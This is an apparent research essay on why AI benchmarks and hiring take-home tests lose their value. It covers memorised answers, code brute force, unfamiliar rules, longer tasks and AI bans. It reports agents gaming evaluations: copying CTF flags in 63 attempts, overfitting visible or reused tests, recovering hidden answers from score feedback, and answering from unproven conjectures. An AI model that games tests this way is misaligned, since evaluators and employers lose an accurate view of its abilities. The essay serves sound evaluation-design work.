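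The human results make it unlikely that the new questions are harder, at least for people. The fall could also be because search engines cover obscure recent pages less well, but the human testers had to rely on web search too. A more convincing explanation is that models answered some of the older questions from memory, especially since Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without searching.

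This protection is temporary. The 90 days ended in the first half of 2026, when Fan and colleagues built the benchmark, and newer models can learn those facts in training. The questions are also on Hugging Face, where Han and colleagues' agents found answers to the older benchmarks. In October, Pang and colleagues reported a LiveBrowseComp score of 48.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, up from 38.3% in Fan and colleagues' tests. The teams ran the model with different software, which could explain the whole increase, so the higher score isn't yet evidence that the questions have leaked.

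Evaluators can write new questions every few months, but each set takes many hours of skilled work. The sets will also differ somewhat in difficulty, so scores on different sets can't be compared directly. Recent facts are useful mainly for testing search. Asking about last month's earthquake, for example, is a poor test of whether a model can reason about geology.

### Live security contests

Capture-the-flag contests give security researchers a steady supply of new problems that other people write. Participants break into programs or decode messages to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, which proves that they solved the challenge. Hundreds of these contests take place each year. Participants often publish their solutions afterwards, which helps students but weakens benchmarks made from old contests.

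Lee and colleagues measured how much search helps an agent on NYU CTF Bench, a collection of challenges from 2017 to 2023. Their agent solved 12.6% of the challenges without a search tool and 24.1% with one. They found 71 attempts to cheat in its records. In 63 of them, the agent copied the flag from somewhere else, and in the other eight it followed a published solution. Search also helped the agent legitimately in some cases. For one challenge, it read a general guide to common weaknesses in programs and then worked out the attack itself, much as a human contestant would.

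The CTFusion system enters agents in contests that are still running, before any solutions exist. All the agents share one team account, so they don't fill the public scoreboard. A program between them and the contest keeps each agent's progress separate and passes on only the first correct flag for each challenge. Agents that solve the same challenge later get credit in the experiment without affecting the contest.

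In five contests in 2025, the agents solved an average of 6.3% of challenges, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. These agents didn't have the added search tool, so copying from web pages is unlikely to explain much of the gap. The models may have memorised old solutions in training, or the new challenges may have been harder. Contest ratings suggest the difficulty was broadly similar, but Lee and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations.

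They also told the agents not to use anything they remembered about the old challenges. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 13.6% (49 of 360) to 9.7% (35 of 360). This is only weak evidence of memorisation. The instruction ruled out all knowledge from training, so the agents could have avoided using ordinary security knowledge too, and a difference of 14 successes could partly be luck.

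A live contest happens only once, so evaluators can't rerun it to get a more precise score or to test a model that comes out a month later. The models in this study, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are far behind current ones, so their low success rates don't show what agents can do now. But the three models finished in the same order in the live contests as on the old benchmark. As with the new pictures for ImageNet, the old questions misrepresented how much the models could do but still ranked them correctly, though three models are very few to judge by.

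## Questions that can be answered by writing code

An agent that can't find the answer to a question online may still be able to compute it. The most direct way is to list every possible case and count the ones that fit. For questions about chance, the agent can run a simulation. Suppose a question asks how likely three random points on a circle are to lie within the same half of it. The person who set the question wants an argument from symmetry, but the agent can simulate a million random triples, usually get within 0.001 of 0.75, and submit 3/4.

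A program can also compute a number to many decimal places and search for a simple formula that matches it. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... is about 1.644934, and a search would quickly match it with π²/6, which took mathematicians more than 80 years to find. If the test comes with a way to check answers, as programming tests often do, the agent can generate candidates until one passes.

### Counting digit sums

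How many positive integers up to 1,000 have a digit sum divisible by 7? The digits of 59 add up to 14, so 59 counts. A student working by hand would count the ways three digits can add up to 7, 14 or 21, leaving out combinations that need a digit above 9, and get 36 + 75 + 28 = 139. A short loop that tests all 1,000 numbers gives the same answer, and writing it takes no insight.

Now raise the limit to 10^100. At a billion numbers a second, the loop would need about 10^91 seconds, far longer than the universe has existed. But a program can keep running totals, as in the domino example, with one for each of the seven remainders that a digit sum can leave when divided by 7. Let $c_n(r)$ be the number of strings of $n$ digits, with zeros allowed at the front, whose digit sum leaves remainder $r$. Then

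$$c_{n+1}(r) = \sum_{d=0}^{9} c_n(r-d)$$

where remainders wrap round, so that one below 0 is 6. Each of the 100 digits takes 7 × 10 additions, or 7,000 in all, and at the end the program subtracts one because zero isn't positive. Someone has to notice that only the remainder matters, but any current model knows the technique.

Finally, the evaluation can ask for a proof that the share of such numbers approaches one in seven as the limit rises through the powers of ten. At 10^100 the share matches 1/7 to more than 60 decimal places, but neither program can check every limit. The digits 0 to 6 each lead to a different remainder, so they spread the numbers evenly across the remainders, and only 7, 8 and 9 can make the counts uneven. With each extra digit, the gap between the counts for the most common and least common remainders can therefore at most triple, while the number of digit strings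 goes up tenfold. After $n$ digits the gap is at most $3^n$ out of $10^n$ strings, or $0.3^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

Current models can write that proof too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* reports that AI systems solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs.

Changing the question changes which ability it tests. With a limit of 1,000, it tests careful counting if the test taker has no computer and almost nothing if they have one. With a limit of 10^100, it tests knowledge of a programming technique, and the proof tests whether someone can reason about infinitely many cases at once. A teacher who wants to measure careful counting learns little from the harder versions, even if a simple loop can't solve them.

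Designers can estimate in advance how much writing code would help answer a question. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) used an AI model to grade mathematics problems on a five-point scale. Problems whose wording nearly specifies a standard algorithm get a 5, and problems that computation can't solve, such as requests for a formal proof, get a 1. The digit-sum question would get a 5 with a limit of 1,000, probably a 4 with a limit of 10^100, and a 1 if it asked for a proof.

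### Contest scores with and without code

Researchers often use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, to measure the effect of code. *TeamTR* (2026) reports that contestants have three hours for 15 problems and can't use calculators. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a format that suits a program well.

*From Proof to Program* (2025) compared models with and without a code interpreter on 1,679 contest-level problems, chosen because Python helps with them but isn't enough to solve them. The interpreter raised the share of correct final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points but made the reasoning worse. In side-by-side comparisons of reasoning, models without the interpreter won up to 41.5% more often. Models with it made fewer arithmetic errors but more errors of logic and assumption. An evaluator who checked only final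 answers would have missed the decline in reasoning.

In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) tested small open models on several contests, including AIME 2025 and 2026 and HMMT, a student tournament run by Harvard and MIT. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B under three conditions and for ASTER-4B, which another team had trained from Qwen3-4B to use Python.

| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | Average of five contests and problem sets |
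|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no code | 73.1% | 76.7% | 50.2% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, given Python | 69.6% | 72.3% | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| ASTER-4B, trained to use Python | 84.6% | 78.8% | 73.1% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by Hwang and colleagues to reason in Python | 85.8% | 86.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% |

Just giving the model an interpreter didn't help. Its scores fell by about four points on each contest shown, well within the margins of error of 13 to 16 points. The interpreter may not have helped because the model finished its reasoning in words and ran code only to confirm the result, a habit that Hwang and colleagues describe.

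After the team trained the model to reason in Python, its average score rose by 13 points, and 99.2% of its final answers came from the interpreter's output. It did about as well as a model from the same family that is almost 60 times larger, which averaged 75.2% without code. Some of the gain may come from extra practice at mathematics, since the team didn't give another version the same amount of training without code. Still, a small model can answer most of the contest's problems by programming, even though the contest bans calculators.

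These models had Python but no web search, so search can't explain the differences. Many published comparisons don't let readers separate the effects of the two tools. For instance, Claude Mythos Preview had both when it got its higher score on Humanity's Last Exam.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* comes closer to isolating the effect of search. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 research-level problems on the ChatGPT website, where it had web search and code. It also solved six in Epoch's usual setup, whose instructions offer Python but no search. Only four problems were solved in both runs, and with that much variation due to chance, search could easily have helped with a problem or two without changing the total. The instructions and the software around the model also differed between the runs.

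### How FrontierMath tried to rule out guessing

FrontierMath, the benchmark those problems came from, is the most thorough attempt to write mathematics questions that a machine can mark but can't answer by guessing or brute force. Epoch AI released it in November 2024 after working with more than 60 mathematicians, and its problems are new and mostly private. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* explains that the answers are usually whole numbers or exact expressions. Only the final answer counts.

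According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, FrontierMath problems had to have less than a 1% chance of being guessed without doing the mathematics, and a script had to be able to verify the answer in under a minute. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the current setup, in which a model submits a small Python function that must return its answer within 30 seconds. Each program the model runs while working has the same limit. These limits rule out the crudest enumeration, though a model can run many programs before it uses up its budget of a million tokens (pieces of text).

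The 1% rule works against blind guessing. Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, now has 41 private problems, so blind guessing would get less than half a problem right on average. But a model with a Python tool can compute the first few cases, spot a pattern, and apply it to the case in question.

Such patterns can be wrong. If you put points on a circle and draw a line between every pair, the lines cut the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. With six points the maximum is 31, not 32. But the pattern is often right, and a test that marks only final answers gives full credit for it.

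In Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores*, 14 mathematicians reviewed records of 29 attempts by OpenAI's o3-mini-high at FrontierMath problems. Thirteen of the attempts reached the right answer. In one of these, the model makes a correct conjecture and uses it to get the answer but, in a reviewer's words, "does not even attempt to prove that conjecture". Epoch AI calls this "cheesing". The reviewers found it in a substantial minority of the correct attempts, though more often the model had solved the problem as intended. The sample is small, the model is now very old, and OpenAI supplied the records from its own test runs.

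Some problems also seem to have broken the rule. In the comments on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a mathematician who wrote some of the problems calls unguessable answers a critical constraint, but adds that another contributor hadn't fully taken in the requirement. Reviewers judged two problems in a sample too easy to guess.

Later models also avoided some of the intended work on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two problems by Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University. GPT-5.2 Pro solved both, and earlier models had solved one each. Pantone accepted the solutions as valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro apparently skipped much of the work on one problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about,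 so the Python time limits were irrelevant.

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated (量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026, a Chinese news report).

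That last problem was also one of Pantone's. He said that earlier models had always looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own. So Astra solved the most shortcut-resistant problem in the set with ordinary mathematics. Pantone's remark covers only one problem, but it counts against the idea that the models have improved mostly through clever guessing.

The 97.6% is for a revised version of the benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of its 350 problems and removed 12 others. A program can easily mark an exact final answer, but when the answer key is wrong, the program will mark correct solutions as failures.

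### Larger numbers and hidden tests

Making the numbers larger often rules out only the simplest programs. Suppose we raise the limit in the digit-sum question again, to a 1 followed by 10^18 zeros, and ask for the last nine digits of the count. A program that works through one digit at a time would now take too long. But a standard method combines the totals for $n$ digits into the totals for $2n$, and about 60 such doublings are enough.

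Asking for a large case can still be informative if the question also asks for small ones. A sample question for IMProofBench, a benchmark of mathematical proofs, asks for $N(3)$, $N(8)$ and $N(1000)$, as well as a general proof. A test taker who gets $N(3)$ and $N(8)$ but not $N(1000)$ may have counted cases without finding the general rule. The benchmark's website also lets authors try a question on a current AI model as soon as they write it, which is a much better check than the author's guess about what is too big to compute.

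The usual precaution in programming tests is to hide some of the test cases. Suppose the task is to write a program that answers the digit-sum question for any limit, and the visible tests use limits of 10, 100 and 1,000. A program that only stores the answers 1, 13 and 139 passes all three but fails a hidden test with a limit of 5,000. SpecBench, described by Shao and colleagues, measures this kind of cheating by the gap between an agent's results on visible and hidden tests.

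Hidden tests don't protect an evaluation if the agent gets detailed feedback on them. If a test has 100 hidden yes-or-no answers and the system reports the total score after each submission, an agent can learn all 100 in about 100 submissions by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the total goes up or down. In another benchmark, EdgeBench, agents also tuned their programs to random test data that the evaluator had reused. Using fresh data for the final score and capping the number of submissions prevents both problems.

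Hidden tests catch fake solutions, but a good AI model will write a correct, general program that passes them. The tests therefore don't help an employer distinguish candidates who did the task themselves from those who delegated it to a model.

### Proofs and marks for method

If a test requires a proof, a guess earns no credit, however good the numerical evidence. But an expert needs a long time to check a proof written in ordinary language. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark that avoids this by requiring proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The benchmark has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. Agents may experiment with Python and a computer algebra system, but the checker accepts only a complete proof or disproof of the exact statement.

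With one attempt per conjecture, $300 and 72 hours, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures and four other models settled none. This set is much harder than Tier 4, so the low scores don't show how much difference the proof requirement made by itself. The set also didn't resist AI for long. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the conjectures had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs.

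Requiring formal proofs also tests a model's ability to formalize its argument. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points, its proof in ordinary language filled 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain. A model that fails on this benchmark may have found the mathematical idea but run out of money while formalizing it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains the opposite choice for a separate collection of unsolved problems, which includes only problems whose answers are easy to verify.

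Evaluators can also mark the method. Naskręcki, who wrote a Tier 4 problem, divided its solution into seven steps and checked which of them an AI model found in each of 11 attempts. Only one attempt reached the right answer, but together the attempts covered most of the solution. Marking the steps can distinguish an attempt that failed at the end from one that made no progress, whereas marking only the final answer gives all ten failed attempts the same zero.

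Expert readers are expensive, and Epoch AI needed 14 of them for 29 records. A written explanation may also differ from how the model reached its answer. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem but didn't examine it. In a take-home, a written explanation is even weaker evidence about the candidate, because the AI model that solved the problem can also explain the solution well.

### Scores with and without tools

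When the test taker is an AI model, evaluators can also run the test under several conditions and publish all the scores. Two tools require four conditions. Suppose a model scores 40% unaided, 50% with code, 48% with search and 53% with both. Code adds ten points to the unaided score but only five when the model can already search, because the model can answer some questions with either tool. Readers couldn't tell how much each tool contributed from the 40% and 53% scores alone.

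The runs must also match in everything else. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Most of that gap may come from differences in reasoning time rather than from Python. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, said that OpenAI had given the model drastically more time to reason than users could get.

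Paired scores don't make a test more resistant. They only show how much of a score depends on the tools.

### "Mathematicians and engineers use computers too"

One argument for allowing code is that an agent that answers a question by running a loop is doing what any sensible professional would do. Mathematicians compute examples to find out what might be true, and engineers need to run their programs to do their jobs. On this view, a test that forbids running code measures a skill with no use outside exams.

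That is a good reason to allow code in tests of research or engineering, as FrontierMath does. AIME is meant to find students who reason well, and its organisers would need different problems if they allowed Python.

Using computers professionally also includes knowing when their output isn't enough. Epoch AI reports that one Tier 4 author thought models got his problem wrong because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. When he met the same problem in his own research, he had to attempt the proof, and the truth turned out to be more subtle. A good test that allows code would include cases like this, in which the obvious program gives a convincing but wrong answer.

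The comparison with professional practice has a further limit for human candidates. A mathematician who writes a loop has decided what to count and why the count answers the question, but a candidate can skip both decisions by pasting the question into an AI model.

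## Unfamiliar rules and longer tasks

Hume's first take-home relied on length to keep AI models from doing all the work, and the third relies on unfamiliar rules. Designers who want a test to remain hard for AI usually propose making it longer or making its rules less familiar.

Unfamiliar rules ought to help an evaluation resist AI assistance because models draw on examples they have seen. A model has seen thousands of programs that sort a list, so it can write another by adapting them. Under new rules, it has to work out what each rule implies, and its habits can get in the way. If + means subtraction in a toy programming language, for example, a model that has seen + used for addition millions of times has to override that habit whenever the sign appears. Human candidates have to adjust too, but they lose less of an advantage because they have far less experience to draw on.

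Researchers have tried three ways to make a task unfamiliar: rewording it, changing one of its rules, and inventing a whole new system of rules.

### Rewording a familiar assignment

In *Impeding LLM-assisted Cheating in Introductory Programming Assignments via Adversarial Perturbation*, Salim, Yang and colleagues (2024) altered homework from two introductory courses at the University of Arizona to make AI models go wrong while keeping it just as understandable to students. They swapped words for synonyms, gave files and functions random names, and replaced letters with lookalikes, such as à for a. They also replaced some of the text with pictures of the same words. The page looked almost the same, but the text had gaps when a student copied it into a chatbot.

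Thirty students who had already passed the courses each tried to solve three assignments with ChatGPT, nearly all of them using GPT-3.5. Their solutions to the unaltered assignments averaged 71%. No single kind of change reduced that score by more than about 31%, and two of the seven kinds had no effect. The paper's summary reports a 77% reduction, but this counts only the most effective change for each assignment. That inflates the figure, because with only six assignments and as few as three students on some versions, some changes probably came out best by luck. An instructor would also have to know in advance which change would work best for each assignment.

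The most effective change was to replace letters throughout the assignment with lookalikes. Students noticed this in 14 of 16 cases, but most of them failed to bypass it. A current agent could easily do so by reading a screenshot of the page or running a short script that restores the ordinary letters. Salim and colleagues thought the effect might not last. They tried 1,113 altered prompts on GPT-4, which did better than GPT-3.5 on 281 and worse on 107.

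The idea is still in use. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) changes words in theory problems that might trigger a memorised version, then adds lookalike characters, and reports that this fools all the popular models. It argues that students who can't get a correct answer from AI do the work themselves. That may be true of students who paste the text in and give up. But the lookalike characters only interfere with how the model receives the question, and a model that receives it correctly can solve the problem about as easily as before. The trick can also harm honest students who are blind, because their screen readers get the same garbled text as the chatbot.

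### A familiar task in a strange language

An agent can't undo a changed rule by cleaning up the text. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, took 80 ordinary programming problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, and required the answers in one of five obscure languages. Brainfuck, the best known, has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change them by one at a time. To print the letter A, whose code number is 65, a program can add 8 to a cell eight times and then add 1:

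`++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.`

GitHub, where programmers share code, has about 340 times as many projects labelled Python as Brainfuck. Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like a play, has 11 projects. Sharma and Chopra also reasoned that AI companies have no commercial motive to train models on such languages.

The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, they had the documentation but no web access. No model solved more than nine of the 80 problems in any of these languages, even with up to five rounds of feedback from running the program, and all the solved problems were from the easiest quarter. In Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and line breaks mean anything, models often wrote visible characters, as they would in other languages. Worked examples and repeated attempts barely helped, and Sharma and Chopra concluded that the results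 showed a real limit on what the models could do.

About three months later, the same two researchers and a colleague described a way past it in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026). They gave coding agents the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could run programs any number of times, keep files from one problem to the next, and submit up to three answers per problem.

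| Model and conditions | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, up to five rounds of feedback | 0% | 2.5% | 11.2% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.4 as an agent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent | 100% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% |

GPT-5.4 ran at the same reasoning setting in both studies, so the gain came from the protocol. But access to an interpreter isn't enough by itself. In an earlier test reported on the EsoLang-Bench website, OpenAI's Codex agent had one and solved only 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems.

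The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck instead of writing it by hand, though the instructions had not suggested this. The program had names for the memory cells and reusable pieces for arithmetic. On one problem, Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a generator that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed them all. When Sharma and colleagues forbade generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27, down from 64.

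A rule that only makes familiar work awkward protects a test until an agent writes a tool for the awkward part. Weaker agents couldn't build the tool, but some could use it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems by itself and still 12 after reading a description of the strategy. With a small library of helper code that contained no answers, it solved 64. If one person publishes such a library for a hiring test, every later candidate can give it to their AI model.

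The obscure languages did distinguish between models for a while. The six agents' average scores ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%, while their scores on SWE-bench Verified were within 6.6 points of each other. But GPT-5.4 has already reached the top of the scale, so newer models can't score much higher.

Hume's puzzles may resist generators better, since they reward the shortest program and generators tend to write long ones. But an agent could write a simulator of the puzzle and use it to test millions of short programs. If each line can hold any of 20 instructions, there are 64 million six-line programs, which a computer can test one by one. There are about ten trillion ten-line programs, and testing those would take much longer unless the agent had some way to rule most of them out.

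### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning benchmarks devised by researcher François Chollet, went furthest in making a test unfamiliar. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small puzzle games with no instructions or stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or select a cell. The player has to discover by experimenting what the controls do, what counts as winning, and then how to win.

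The designers avoided anything a player could know from elsewhere, including words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go". They treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They also tested the games with up to a million random moves to make sure that a player couldn't beat any level after the introductory one by luck.

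*Schema* (2026), which describes an agent tested on the games, explains that 25 of them are public, 55 are semi-private games that the organisers use to test models, and 55 are kept for a competition. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many moves that takes compared with a person seeing the game for the first time. The penalty for extra moves is quadratic, so a player who needs twice as many as the person gets about a quarter of the credit for that level. Thinking and tool calls don't count as moves, so an agent that can write code could build its own copy of a game and practise there without lowering its score.

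At the launch in March 2026, the foundation reported that humans could solve 100% of the games and that the best AI systems scored below 1%. These figures aren't quite comparable. The designers kept only games that people had solved, so the 100% results from that selection and doesn't mean that each person solved every game. The AI figure also includes the penalty for wasted moves. Still, most of the games take people only a few minutes, and the models made almost no progress on them.

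OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were still scoring below 1% when the foundation analysed 160 of their runs, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high if the harness kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it got too long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 finished all six levels of a public game in which no leading model had got past the first. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reached 100% on the public games by putting Claude Opus 5, which scored 30% by itself, into a larger agent system.

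Public games are weak evidence because a team can adjust its system to them. But on 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for the semi-private games under two set-ups. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its internal reasoning and condenses long histories, as OpenAI had done. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results that the foundation released in December.

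| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | no score given |

The games had thus resisted AI for a little over five months. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which is a fairer comparison with people than the 100% figure from the launch.

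Human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, so letting a model keep its reasoning hardly gives it an unfair advantage. The Standard harness is useful for comparing different companies' models on equal terms, and their scores on it still differ. But an employer can't impose that harness on the software a candidate runs at home.

Much cheaper systems do well too. The foundation's competition requires teams to run their agents offline on limited hardware. The agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) ran an openly available model on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It tests its guesses about a game with a few moves at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The winning entry scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed.

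Some of the original difficulty may have had little to do with unfamiliar rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text in place of the coloured grids, keeping the logic as close as possible. In that form, people no longer needed fewer steps than the AI model. This suggests that the early models may have struggled partly because they were bad at seeing the grid, though five imperfect copies aren't enough to establish it.

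### Once the format is public

A new kind of puzzle stops being unfamiliar once models train on it, and published examples make that training easy. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how this can happen even when the test questions stay secret. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, a secret one will probably resemble something the model has practised.

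The foundation believes that this happened to its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. Their puzzles use coloured grids stored as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it didn't mention the benchmark or tell the model which number stood for which colour, but the model named the right colours in its reasoning. The model must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training, though this doesn't show how much of its score came from practice.

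The series has become less durable with each version. The first lasted from 2019 to 2024. The second came out in March 2025, and the best competition score rose from 24% that year to 91.25% in December 2026. Practice on the public games may have helped GPT-6 Astra on the third, but it can't explain the whole rise, because GPT-5.6 tripled its score when two settings were changed, with no new training.

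GPT-6 Astra solved games it had never seen, so it has become good at learning new rules in general. ARC Prize describes how the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for planning moves. The best argument that unfamiliarity can last is that designers can always invent more rules, and the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas. But another set of rules that a person can learn in 20 minutes would probably not stop the model for long, and a hiring test can't use rules that take people much longer to learn.

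### Why length used to help

Long tasks were hard for AI models because each step was another chance to make a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from an error would finish a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time, and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so early agents lost track of what they had tried and why during long tasks.

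METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, compared agents with more than 60 human experts on seven open-ended research tasks in machine learning. When both had two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. The 32 hours were split across several attempts and only the best one counted, so that result doesn't measure what anyone could do in a single long effort. Still, the agents clearly gained less from extra time than the experts did.

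An employer who saw those results could reasonably have decided that a day-long test was safe. Hume's original four-hour limit depended on the same weakness in the models and worked for a little over a year.

Agents improved quickly at long tasks partly because they learned to check their work. If the agent with the 1% error rate catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and it finishes the 100-step task 90% of the time. A modest improvement on single steps can therefore greatly increase the chance of finishing a long task. Keeping notes and condensing the history, which helped a lot on ARC-AGI-3, also make agents less likely to lose context.

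In early 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning it could finish tasks that take a person that long half of the time. By November 2026, the best models' time horizon had reached about a working week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, extending a two-hour test to a full working day gains the designer about seven months. A test would have to last longer than a week to exceed what the best models can already do, and few people would apply for a job that required such a long test.

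The week-long figure is for a success rate of 50%. If an agent is equally likely to fail at any point, one that finishes a 40-hour task half the time will finish a 13-hour task 80% of the time and a task of about 35 minutes 99% of the time. The shorter figures are more relevant to a company that wants dependable work, but the longer one is more relevant to a test designer, because a candidate can run the agent several times and submit the best result if the test shows which one is best.

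METR's human times also come from skilled people who are new to the project. Someone who has worked on a system for a year may be much faster, so agents may be further from replacing that person than the time horizon suggests. That doesn't help an employer testing applicants, who are also new to the task.

The measurements mostly cover tasks that a program can check, and models do less well on other tasks. A long task without a clear score may still resist AI assistance, but the employer then needs someone to judge the results.

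### Finding where models fail

A designer can still look for the point where current models get stuck and start the test there, as Hume did with Claude Opus 4 for the second version of the take-home. People also need to be able to get past that point within the time limit, so the ARC designers had outside testers play every game.

A single failure doesn't show where a model gets stuck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 puzzles. If a designer runs it once on each puzzle and keeps the 20 or so that it fails, the model will seem unable to solve any of them, but it will solve about half on the next run. The designer therefore has to run the model several more times on the remaining puzzles.

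The check also has to give the model everything it would have when a candidate uses it. GPT-5.4 solved five of the 80 Brainfuck problems with five rounds of feedback but 79 in a coding agent, so a designer who tried only the first setup would have underestimated what candidates could submit. The designer should let the model run code, write its own tools and keep its files and reasoning, and should also try giving it any helper code candidates might share.

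Larger computing budgets also matter. Hume had a replacement test that looked ready, but Opus 4.5 solved it when allowed to think longer. Running this check at lower reasoning effort can produce a worse score and cost more. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% on ARC-AGI-3 at medium effort, for about $48,000. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% for about $26,000, because it needed fewer moves to solve each game. With the Provider Adapter, the best run cost about $340 per game, much less than hiring the wrong engineer.

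Employers need to recheck their tests whenever a new model is released. Anthropic could try its take-home test on Claude models before releasing them, but most employers get a new model on the same day as their candidates, so they need to recheck within days and have a replacement ready. Even tests that models fail by a wide margin need rechecking, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in less than six months.

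## Banning AI, supervising the test, or grading how AI is used

An employer who doesn't want to write a new test after every model release can keep the old task and change the conditions. A coding question that any AI model can answer may still separate strong candidates from weak ones at a whiteboard. Some employers now forbid AI, watch candidates work or question them about what they submitted. Others allow AI and grade how candidates use it, and a few have dropped the coding test.

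### What a ban needs

Anthropic's staff use Claude every day, but the company bans AI from most of its hiring tests. It explains in *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) that it wants to see how candidates think through problems in real time. On applications, candidates should write the first draft themselves and may then use Claude to improve it. The application rule used to be stricter. In February 2025, 404 Media's *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications* described a form that required applicants to agree not to use AI assistants at all. Nobody can tell from a finished application who wrote the first draft, so the newer rule depends on applicants' honesty as much as the old one did.

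The consulting firm McKinsey requires candidates in its virtual assessments to be alone and use one screen, without other apps, websites, calculators or prepared notes. Those who break the rules may lose an offer, or face limits on future applications or legal action. An interviewer can at least check the room by asking the candidate to turn the camera round.

*Interviewing in the age of AI*, an essay by a software engineer on dein.fr, defends banning AI in interviews even for jobs in which everyone uses it. It argues that employers should look for things that take years to build, such as reasoning and deep expertise, because current AI tools are quick to learn and soon change. The author admits to having no data and thinks a proper experiment is almost impossible because no company would risk losing good candidates to run one.

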